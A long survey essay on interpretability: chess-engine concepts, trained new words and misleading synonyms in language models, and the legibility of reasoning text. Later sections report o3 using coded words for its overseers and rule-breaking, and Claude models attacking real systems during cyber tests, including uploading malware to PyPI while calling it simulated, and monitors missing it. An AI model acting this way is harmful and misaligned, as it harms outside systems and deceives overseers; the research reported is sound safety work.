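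The study shows at most that the concepts can be taught by example, because nobody in it tried to learn from a description. A good test of a description would be to give it to players who had not seen the examples and check whether they solved more puzzles. A grandmaster who can use a concept but can't describe it would have trouble telling a safety team what to look for.

Later work tried to put engines' ideas into words and to measure the results. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why the engine Stockfish preferred one move to another, and had them write each reason as a short program that returns true or false for any position. A good reason should be true of positions that follow from the better move and keep its advantage. It should be false of positions that follow from the worse move, and of positions where a later mistake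 loses the better move's advantage. A reason's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

When the models proposed their own reasons, the average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. Many of the reasons fitted the examples but had little to do with who was winning, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". Press and Golubev then had the models build a collection of general motifs, tested on 200,000 positions, and choose reasons from it. This raised the averages to between 17% and 30%. The scoring is harsh, since a reason that is true of every position gets zero, while random answers would average about 35%. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the two methods than for judging how much of a move the reasons explain. Press and Golubev do not claim to recover the engine's internal reasoning.

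They also asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations, one from each method. The players chose the higher-scoring explanation 61% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 50% to 72%), and two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. Even experts could not reliably pick the explanation that held up on new positions, which supports the premise that readers sometimes settle for a simpler but wrong description.

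### Human concepts in the layers of another chess model

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines where a strong chess model holds concepts that people already have. The model is a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained it for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* on positions from 10 million human games, using evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish as the correct answers. Given a position and a candidate move, the model predicts the chance of winning. By comparing these predictions for all legal moves, it plays fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

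Lomasov and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on six concepts, using labelled positions from a standard test suite. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. In layers 2 and 5, the better probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15, near the end of the network, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. They describe this as a drift "toward alien representations".

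They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. For probes trained on standard chess, accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% on Chess960 with one method and from 80% to 68% with another. The abstract gives the overall fall as 10–20%, but the detailed results show falls of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. For control of the centre, accuracy with one method fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%.

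Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. However, the probes themselves may have depended on cues common in standard chess. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had about 32 positive examples per concept to fit a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space. With so little data, a probe might well miss a concept that the model did represent.

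### Two readings of the fall

The deeper layers of the chess transformer may hold other concepts. AlphaZero gives this some support, because human concepts became no easier to read in its later layers, and Schut and colleagues found their unfamiliar concepts there. But AlphaZero is a different network that learned in a different way. The probes in the chess transformer failed to detect six familiar concepts, but they did not detect any unfamiliar ones.

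The other reading is that the concepts are still there in a form the probes can't read. This is possible because, as McGrath and colleagues explain, a linear probe measures how easily information can be extracted by simple means, and later computation can make that easier or harder. A more flexible probe might show whether this reading is right, but the most flexible of the three that Lomasov and colleagues tried performed poorly throughout. It scored only 57% to 67% on standard chess, so its failure in deep layers is weak evidence about whether the concepts are still there.

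A different tool has had more success in the late layers of a similar model. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, into sparse features. They wrote rules for what some features meant and checked the rules against real positions. One feature in layer 14 was active on the square to which the model was about to move a piece, and its rule was right 99% of the time. Another, in layer 13, marked squares from which a queen or rook could give check, and its rule was right 65% of the time. These are selected examples, but they show that late layers can contain familiar things that a list of strategic concepts would miss.

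They also suggest a more ordinary explanation for the fall. Near the end of its computation, the chess transformer needs an estimate of how good a move is, but it may no longer need the reasons behind that estimate. McGrath and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaZero's later layers may be choosing a move or computing features outside their list.

The accuracies in early layers may also be too high. Two of the three probes read only the activation at the candidate move, which in those layers probably still contains a lot of information about the move itself. If a test position is about advancing a kingside pawn, the best move is often such an advance, and a probe could score well just by recognising it. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this sort of error by also running their probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.

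On this evidence, the second reading and the hiring-committee explanation are at least as likely as alien concepts. Someone who has only the probe can't tell the three apart. A monitor for a human concept could stop working in the deeper layers, and its low score wouldn't show whether the concept had disappeared, changed form or been replaced.

### The cost of translation and the concepts left out

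The AlphaZero study is the better evidence that people can learn something from unfamiliar representations, but it took a lot of work. The researchers discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts. Testing the rest took long hours from grandmasters, who are among the few people who might understand them, and their limited time restricted the study to about four puzzles per concept in each phase. After being taught the concepts, the grandmasters still missed 27 of 51 puzzles. Weaker players might have needed a different method.

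The filters also make it hard to generalise from the concepts that survived. The novelty filter removed directions that human games explained well, so most of what it removed was familiar. At the teachability stage, however, a candidate could drop out because earlier versions of AlphaZero already played that way, because it applied to only one position, or because a student network could not learn it from examples. The 97.6% figure does not separate these cases. The search was also limited to single, sparse directions, so it would have missed concepts with a more complicated form and plans that depend on several concepts at once.

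That was a sensible way to find concepts worth teaching, but it means that the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned. If AlphaZero has useful concepts that are very hard to learn, the study would have excluded them before any person could misunderstand them.

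## Words that a model treats as synonyms and people do not

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Been Kim, who co-wrote that study, has since joined John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in arguing that people need new words to understand AI. In later experiments, the three and a colleague taught a language model new words and then asked it what they meant. Some of its answers were ordinary English words that affected the model in ways people would not expect.

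### The case for new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem. People need to convey their own concepts to a model and learn the concepts it uses. Existing words can mislead because they suggest a match between human and model concepts that may not exist. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the model's version of sentiment its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out yet.

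A new word also has to be at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Similarly, a complete record of a network's computations is too detailed, and tests of its behaviour alone are too coarse.

Their best argument is that people can combine words. They accept that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in existing language, although the description could be long and cumbersome. This is close to the reply to the argument about misunderstanding. But long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Descriptions also grow when they contain other unnamed concepts. Suppose a concept takes 40 words to describe,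 and five of those words stand for other unnamed concepts that take 40 words each. The full description takes 35 + 5 × 40 = 235 words.

One objection is that a new word helps only if people can learn what it means, and is otherwise no better than Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". Hewitt and colleagues agree that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They answer that a successful new word names something just beyond what people already know, which they could grasp with help. This condition is reasonable, but it leaves out the concepts that are hardest to learn, and people may have to try to learn a concept before they know whether they can.

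The position paper includes a small test with Google's Gemma. Gemma graded several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest and lowest grades. When they asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma graded the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among its lowest-graded answers. Someone could learn part of the word's meaning by trying it out, although 0.6 points is a small difference.

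### Training a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed the method and tested it more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). Language models store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in their vocabulary and look it up whenever that token occurs in the input. The method adds one more embedding, for a new word, or neologism.

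1. The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. They take ordinary questions and add a request that contains the new word, such as "Give me a ~short answer". They pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and with one of the model's usual answers.
3. They adjust the new embedding until the model favours the answers that show the concept. All other parameters stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.
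4. They ask the model for synonyms or a description of the word. The training examples contain neither.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, applied the same method to another open model, Mistral 7B. There the new embedding has 4,096 numbers, while the light form of retraining they used for comparison adjusts about 3.4 million. Their version of the training loss comes to

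−ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc)

where *c* is the change during training in the log probability of the answer that shows the concept, *r* is the change for the other answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term favours a wider gap between the two answers. The second keeps training from widening the gap just by making both answers less likely. Before training, *c* and *r* are both 0 and the loss is about 1.39. With β = 0.2, *c* = 5 and *r* = −5, it falls to about 0.44.

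### Testing the model's description

The model's description of a new word may be wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and measure how far the answers move towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

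The researchers trained words for seven concepts in a small version of Gemma and tested each on 100 new questions. They also collected single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. For the descriptions, Gemma answered a 12-item questionnaire, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
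| Long answer | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples. On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, but even the best single synonyms did much worse. This fits the prediction in the reply that a good translation will often be long.

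### What happened with "lack"

The researchers first noticed the phenomenon in an informal experiment. They trained a newly invented word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The synonyms it generated included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". The output also falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers at first thought "lack" was a failure, because they had hoped for a word like "short" or "concise". But when they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe listed three ingredients, followed by the word "Repeat".

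The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65% of the gap. It was far from a perfect substitute, since the average answer was still about 13 times as long as the training examples. But "lack" may have captured something that a plain request for brevity missed. The blog post reports that when the researchers asked Gemma for a single sentence, the answer did not have the terse tone that both "lack" and the new word produced.

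The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the new word. Its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they look unrelated to people but have similar effects on models.

### Whether the synonym is really machine-only

The effect of "lack" may have a more ordinary explanation. Paper Notes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a summary of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, reports that the word also cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5. GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", so it may have read "lack" as a garbled form of that word. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of its meaning and report no test with other readers.

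The strangeness of the request alone probably doesn't explain the effect. "Give me a record answer" is odd, like the request with "lack", but in the main experiment it left Gemma's average unchanged at 42.8 sentences, while "statement" reduced it to 7.0.

Some of the other synonyms may come from the embeddings the words had at the start of training. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) found a similar effect in a related method, where learned tokens stayed close to the words whose embeddings they started from.

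Park and colleagues started from the word "general" and got mostly ordinary synonyms. Their new word for short answers yielded "brief" and "succinct", along with "momentary" and "fleeting". Their new word for child-friendly answers yielded "childlike" and "simple", but Mistral also described such answers with the invented words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word, so a strange word in a model's description may not stand for a strange concept.

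### How plain English can mislead

"Lack" looked wrong, which prompted the researchers to investigate. The synonyms for short answers are more troubling because they look fine. The researchers had trained the new word to make Gemma's answers short, and its synonyms included "exact, precise, accurate". Asking for a "precise" answer cut the average length from 787 words to 451. An auditor who read those synonyms would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the new word made Gemma more careful about facts.

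This problem is different from the one predicted in the reply. The output is short, fluent and easy to read, but it still misleads the reader because the word's effect on the model doesn't match its meaning to people. The same could happen with paragraph-length explanations of activations and with the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

However, the researchers had chosen brevity, an ordinary concept that people can easily name, and Gemma's description was still misleading. The case therefore supports the claim that readers can misunderstand a tool's output, but it gives little evidence about representations unlike human concepts.

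### What plug-in evaluation can and cannot catch

Plug-in evaluation is good at exposing descriptions that have little or no effect. "Solitary" closed only 2% of the gap for frequent use of "like", so it was a poor account of the word's effect. The test also showed that "lack" was worth keeping, though the researchers might otherwise have discarded it.

But a second prompt to a model cannot show whether a person would understand the description. If "precise" means brevity to Gemma, the word can pass the test because Gemma interprets it that way. As with the chess concepts, testing whether people understand the description would require people who had not seen the examples.

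A description can also pass by producing the right score through the wrong behavior. The examples of wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The long description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words, strings of characters or incomplete sentences, and it closed 127% of the gap. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, but someone relying on this description would be badly prepared for answers that are fluent and false.

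Gemini, the stronger model that wrote the long descriptions, may also have worked out the word's meaning partly by observing Gemma's behaviour. In one questionnaire answer, Gemma described its flattering responses as "almost robotic" and overly formal. But other answers were full of compliments to the user, and Gemini's summary correctly called for compliments. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with "like".

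Tests can also miss rare effects. If a word changed the model's behaviour on one question in 1,000, a test with 100 random questions would miss the change about 90% of the time.

Finally, the method needs a way to score the concept, which is easy for sentence counts but harder for concepts that people do not already have. Hewitt and colleagues did train a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. Requests with this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. The word gave them some control over the property but did not show what such answers have in common.

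### Familiar words with unexpected effects

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) includes the comparison with human readers that the "lack" experiment left out. The researchers studied everyday style words, such as "enthusiastic" and "witty", in two small open models. For each word, they estimated what change to the model's input would have the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. They averaged these estimates over 100 prompts and looked for pairs of words with similar effects. Three annotators then judged whether they would expect each pair to go together, and the researchers kept only unanimous judgements.

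When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" article or report, 97% of the time the result was more dishonest than a version written without that word. One such article about the James Webb Space Telescope described water vapour on Mars as a "mind-boggling" new finding. When Mistral 7B edited its answers to be "witty", they became more harassing 78% of the time.

GPT-4 made these comparisons, and in a separate check it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time when the annotators were unanimous. Both models are old and small, so the figures may not apply to current ones, and "more dishonest" could just mean exaggerated. Even so, people who chose these words would have got results they did not expect.

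The forum post *We're talking past our models* describes a case closer to safety work. Its author built a steering vector for "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B from the difference between evil and normal answers. A language model rated the steered text 92.89 out of 100 for evil on average. The author then trained a new word on that text, and Qwen described the word as existential dread with only a hint of evil.

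To check this, the author prompted Qwen for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". These answers scored only 18.71 for evil but projected about as strongly onto the "evil" vector as the steered text did. If a safety team used this vector to detect malice, it could wrongly flag gloomy but harmless text.

The mismatch may lie more in the vector than in Qwen's concept of evil. When the author trained a word on the original evil answers instead of the steered ones, the word came to mean evil. Answers that were "evil but not dreadful" also projected strongly onto the vector, though slightly less so. An alarm based on this vector therefore seems more likely to raise false alarms than to miss malice.

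## Reasoning text that readers cannot follow

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma new words on purpose, but some reasoning models have come to use ordinary words in strange ways without anyone intending it. They do this in the chain of thought, the text they write before answering. This text is already in words, so no tool has to translate it, but readers may misunderstand it or fail to follow it at all.

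### Why people read it, and why training can leave it unreadable

Safety researchers value this text because a person or another AI model can check it for signs of a harmful plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, explains that prompting a model to think out loud makes it more capable and also puts more of the relevant computation into ordinary language. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs.

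Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that this optimises the text largely for reaching a correct final answer. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, two in plain English and two full of odd words, and one of each kind gets the right answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.5. A common training rule makes each text more or less likely in proportion to its reward minus the average, so the two successful texts get +0.5 and the two failures get −0.5. In this example, the rule neither penalises nor favours odd words.

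Reasoning text usually starts out readable because models first learn from human writing. If it becomes hard to read, a reward for correct answers won't make it readable again, so developers sometimes add other rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its V3.2 model a penalty for long reasoning and a reward for not mixing languages, according to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

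### A measurement that depended on the provider

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tried to measure how unreadable the reasoning of several models was. According to Roytburg and colleagues, an AI judge looked for meaningless text. Higher scores meant less readable reasoning. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* report average scores of 4.59 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 4.30 for its successor R1, 3.78 for Alibaba's QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained to imitate R1. They describe Claude's reasoning as the readable exception, though one thinks that grouping the DeepSeek models with OpenAI's o3 as illegible is a serious misstatement.

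*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a second run of Jose's code on R1, with the same graduate-level science questions but a different company hosting the model. The average score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original run, 29.4% of the texts scored above 7, but in the new one none scored above 5. As far as the post's author could tell, both companies stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision. A commenter on the post had also struggled to reproduce the original result.

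The second run suggests that much of R1's apparent illegibility came from the way one company ran the model. DeepSeek had trained R1 on human-style reasoning partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. If R1's true score is nearer 2.30 and R1-Zero's score is accurate, that training worked well, whereas the earlier scores of 4.59 and 4.30 made it look almost useless. The new run covered only R1, so it provides little evidence about the other models.

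### Ordinary words with unusual meanings in o3

Some of the strangest published examples come from o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In 2025, OpenAI published a study of such text with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The Decoder reports that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in o3's reasoning than in ordinary web text. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* wrote that the difference for "overshadow" was as large as 60,000-fold.

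The researchers could work out some of this vocabulary. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with breaking rules. But the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted from one passage to the next. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo says that the vocabulary never settled into fixed meanings. It also grew faster on ordinary science questions than on tests of alignment, so the words probably did not arise mainly as a code for hiding misbehaviour.

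In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked how o3's use of some of these words changed during training. They compared versions of the model saved at successive points, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", but later versions used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever was grading or overseeing the model from outside the story in the prompt. The model also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation. Across five alignment tests, it used that name more often than "OpenAI".

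Although Schoen and Nitishinskaya knew what some of o3's words referred to, they could not read the reason for its misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought. They also had trouble telling whether o3 was treating its situation as training or as a test, because it used the two ideas almost interchangeably.

Like Gemma's misleading synonym "precise", the words "watchers" and "scoreboard" fit easily into normal sentences. They were harder to spot than "disclaim" and "illusions", and the researchers found them only after extensive manual review.

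### What newer models write

Odd usage continued after o3. Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning was stuck in a repetitive loop. Since then, one of the researchers on the o3 study has written in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* that newer models in the GPT-5 family reason in much more conventional English.

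OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a different problem. Astra's reasoning is shorter and less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is more often very short or empty, so monitors that read it perform worse. Their performance mostly recovers when Astra writes more, although in a few tests its wording remains "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible". Astra's final answers were more open than Sol's in two of the tests, which partly makes up for the reduced reasoning. The main difficulty with Astra is missing text, which defining strange words would not fix.

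The reasoning of other companies' models seems easier to follow. A commenter who has read the reasoning of many models, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, has found nothing nearly as strange as o3's, and considers several of these models more capable than o3. This is one person's impression, but it is some evidence against the idea that capable reasoning has to become unreadable.

Readability may also come from training. According to the same discussion, Anthropic used to reward Claude's reasoning text directly. Anthropic has said it stopped with Claude 4.5, but later models still learned from the reasoning of earlier ones. Readable text is easier to monitor, but the training could also have taught a model to leave out things that graders dislike. Training on the text can even make it harder to read. The o3 researcher reports that the long repetitions of "disclaim" and "illusions" appeared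 mostly after safety training, which surprised the researchers.

### Private meaning, shorthand or noise

Text that readers can't follow has three main explanations. The words may have meanings that outsiders don't know, the text may be shorthand for something ordinary, or it may do nothing. Each extra token may also give the model more computing time, whatever the token means.

The shorthand explanation is the easiest to check, because shorthand should take fewer tokens than full text. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines logic puzzles in which DeepSeek V3.2 reasons about animals and abbreviates their names. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full names. The model also dropped verbs, which probably did save some tokens.

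The post argues that V3.2 imitates the way people write hurried notes. In one example from a model's reasoning, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. Since a model doesn't type, the mistake is good evidence that some odd reasoning comes from human text, and a reader who knows how people abbreviate could learn to follow such reasoning. Imitation doesn't explain the phrase "disclaim illusions", though, because nobody writes that in notes.

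The evidence supports a mixture of useless text and text with a private meaning in o3's reasoning. Commenters who disagree about almost everything else accept that the long repetitions are probably useless, but researchers could work out from context what "watchers" meant. Reasoning hidden in text that looks ordinary and unrelated would be more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of this.

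Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by editing the odd passages, letting the model continue from the edited text, and measuring how often it still reaches the right answer.

| Explanation | Delete the passage | Replace it with random words of equal length | Replace it with plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meaning | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds only if the translator has found the meaning |
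| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but the text is longer |
| Extra computing time | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds if the text is as long |
| Noise | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

Deletion alone would separate noise from the rest, but it couldn't show whether the passage had any content. The replacements could, unless the random words distract the model, which would make a useless passage look useful.

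*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies the deletion test to the reasoning of 16 models, without singling out unreadable passages. It measures necessity, which is high when removing a written step tends to change the answer. For R1, necessity was 91–93% on school mathematics problems and 40% on judging whether a text was positive or negative. For Claude Opus, necessity was at most 15% on all six tasks, even though the model answered 86–96% of the questions correctly. Readable reasoning can therefore have little effect on the answer, at least on problems that a model can solve without it.

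A step with low necessity may still have affected the answer, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the text. Roytburg and colleagues found that 16–31% of reasoning steps in some wordier models closely repeated an earlier step. If a model writes an intermediate result twice, deleting either copy may leave the answer unchanged, although deleting both would make it wrong.

### Whether AI readers do better

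AI readers can get through far more text than people can, but they don't necessarily understand it better. Roytburg and colleagues tested how much two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, could learn from the reasoning of 12 larger open models, using 84,396 chains of thought on mathematics, science and logic problems. A small model received the first part of a chain, tried to finish the problem, and then tried again with a longer part. Each larger model's score was the small models' average accuracy over all these attempts, so reasoning scored well if it helped from early on.

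GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved the most problems (81%) but came 11th out of 12 on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 70% and came first. According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest, but the paper's figures show a weaker pattern. DeepSeek-R1 also solved 70% and came third, and the overall correlation between a model's accuracy and its usefulness to weaker readers was only −0.39. Extra length explained part of the ranking but not most of it.

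The two small models used as readers ranked the larger models very similarly, so the results are not a quirk of one reader. The scores also helped to predict whether weak monitors could check mathematical and logical reasoning, but were less helpful for reasoning that depended on facts. However, the study had no human readers, and a text could help a small model without making sense to a person, like the machine-only synonyms in the previous section.

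AI readers have shown no clear advantage with o3's vocabulary. People picked out "watchers" and "scoreboard" by hand, and a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* who had tried putting the odd words in prompts said that models appear confused by them. Another commenter replied that o3 writes its reasoning in a separate channel and may be able to use words there that it cannot explain elsewhere. If so, asking a model to translate its own reasoning would be an unreliable test of whether the text means anything.

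### When fluent text misleads

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left them online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the models had therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. In its chain of thought, Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which seemed to confirm this explanation. A commenter on *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* was sceptical, because a chain of thought doesn't capture everything that goes on in a model.

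Anthropic later revised its explanation, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model explained away even these installations as part of the simulation.

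To check whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, so the model was capable of reading the evidence correctly. In the original reasoning, it had clearly made that judgement only three times, in about 1% of cases. Part of this gap is expected because the copies had not read the claim that there was no internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real.

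Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, those signs should have lowered that share. However, when a line in the transcript stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The stated belief therefore had some effect on the model's behavior, but it explained less than the reasoning text suggested.

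In another incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems until it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Written reasoning can therefore affect what a model does even when it reflects the evidence poorly.

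Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns activations into paragraphs. Of 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the NLA's output indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19%). Using a second tool, Anthropic found slightly more signs of uncertainty than in comparable text. It considers this weak evidence, partly because NLAs sometimes produce false claims. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and prefers to describe the behavior as biased reasoning. It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 had unstated doubts or misread the evidence.

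People understood the sentences, which used "simulated" in its ordinary sense and involved no alien concept, but they mistakenly accepted them as an account of why the model acted. AI monitors made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested new ones on the three main incidents. They caught the other two but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

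## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning was a poor guide to why it acted, so Anthropic also examined its activations. That helps only if people can interpret them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a model's internal state corresponds to words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the Jacobian lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap applied to single neurons.

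### From a small change to a list of words

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a running total that every layer adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the total at an earlier layer. It works poorly in the earlier layers because they encode information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, corrects for this difference.

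1. Take the activation at one layer and position, and change it slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to its size, so a table of numbers can describe them. Each entry shows how much one number in a final activation moves per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian.
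2. Average the tables over many pairs of positions, because a representation may affect a word that comes much later.
3. Average again over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.
4. Multiply the activation of interest by the averaged table, apply the model's own output matrix, and sort the tokens by score.

In symbols:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t)))

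Here h is an activation, ℓ is the layer, t is the position, and t′ is the same position or a later one. W is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used the second-to-last layer as the final one, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

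The averaged table keeps what an activation generally makes the model likely to say and drops effects peculiar to one text. Suppose a change to an activation raises the score of "spider" by 0.9 in one prompt and by 0.7 in another. The same change raises the score of "attic" by 0.8 in the first prompt, which is about an attic, and lowers it by 0.8 in the second. The averages are 0.8 for "spider" and 0 for "attic", so only "spider" ranks high on the list.

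### Reading a bug

One test prompt contains a short Python function that deletes entries from a dictionary, Python's lookup table, while looping over it. The prompt doesn't mention this bug. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, the lens finds the word "ERROR" while Claude reads the code. The word is useful because it suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the bug, and it might also appear for code that handles errors correctly.

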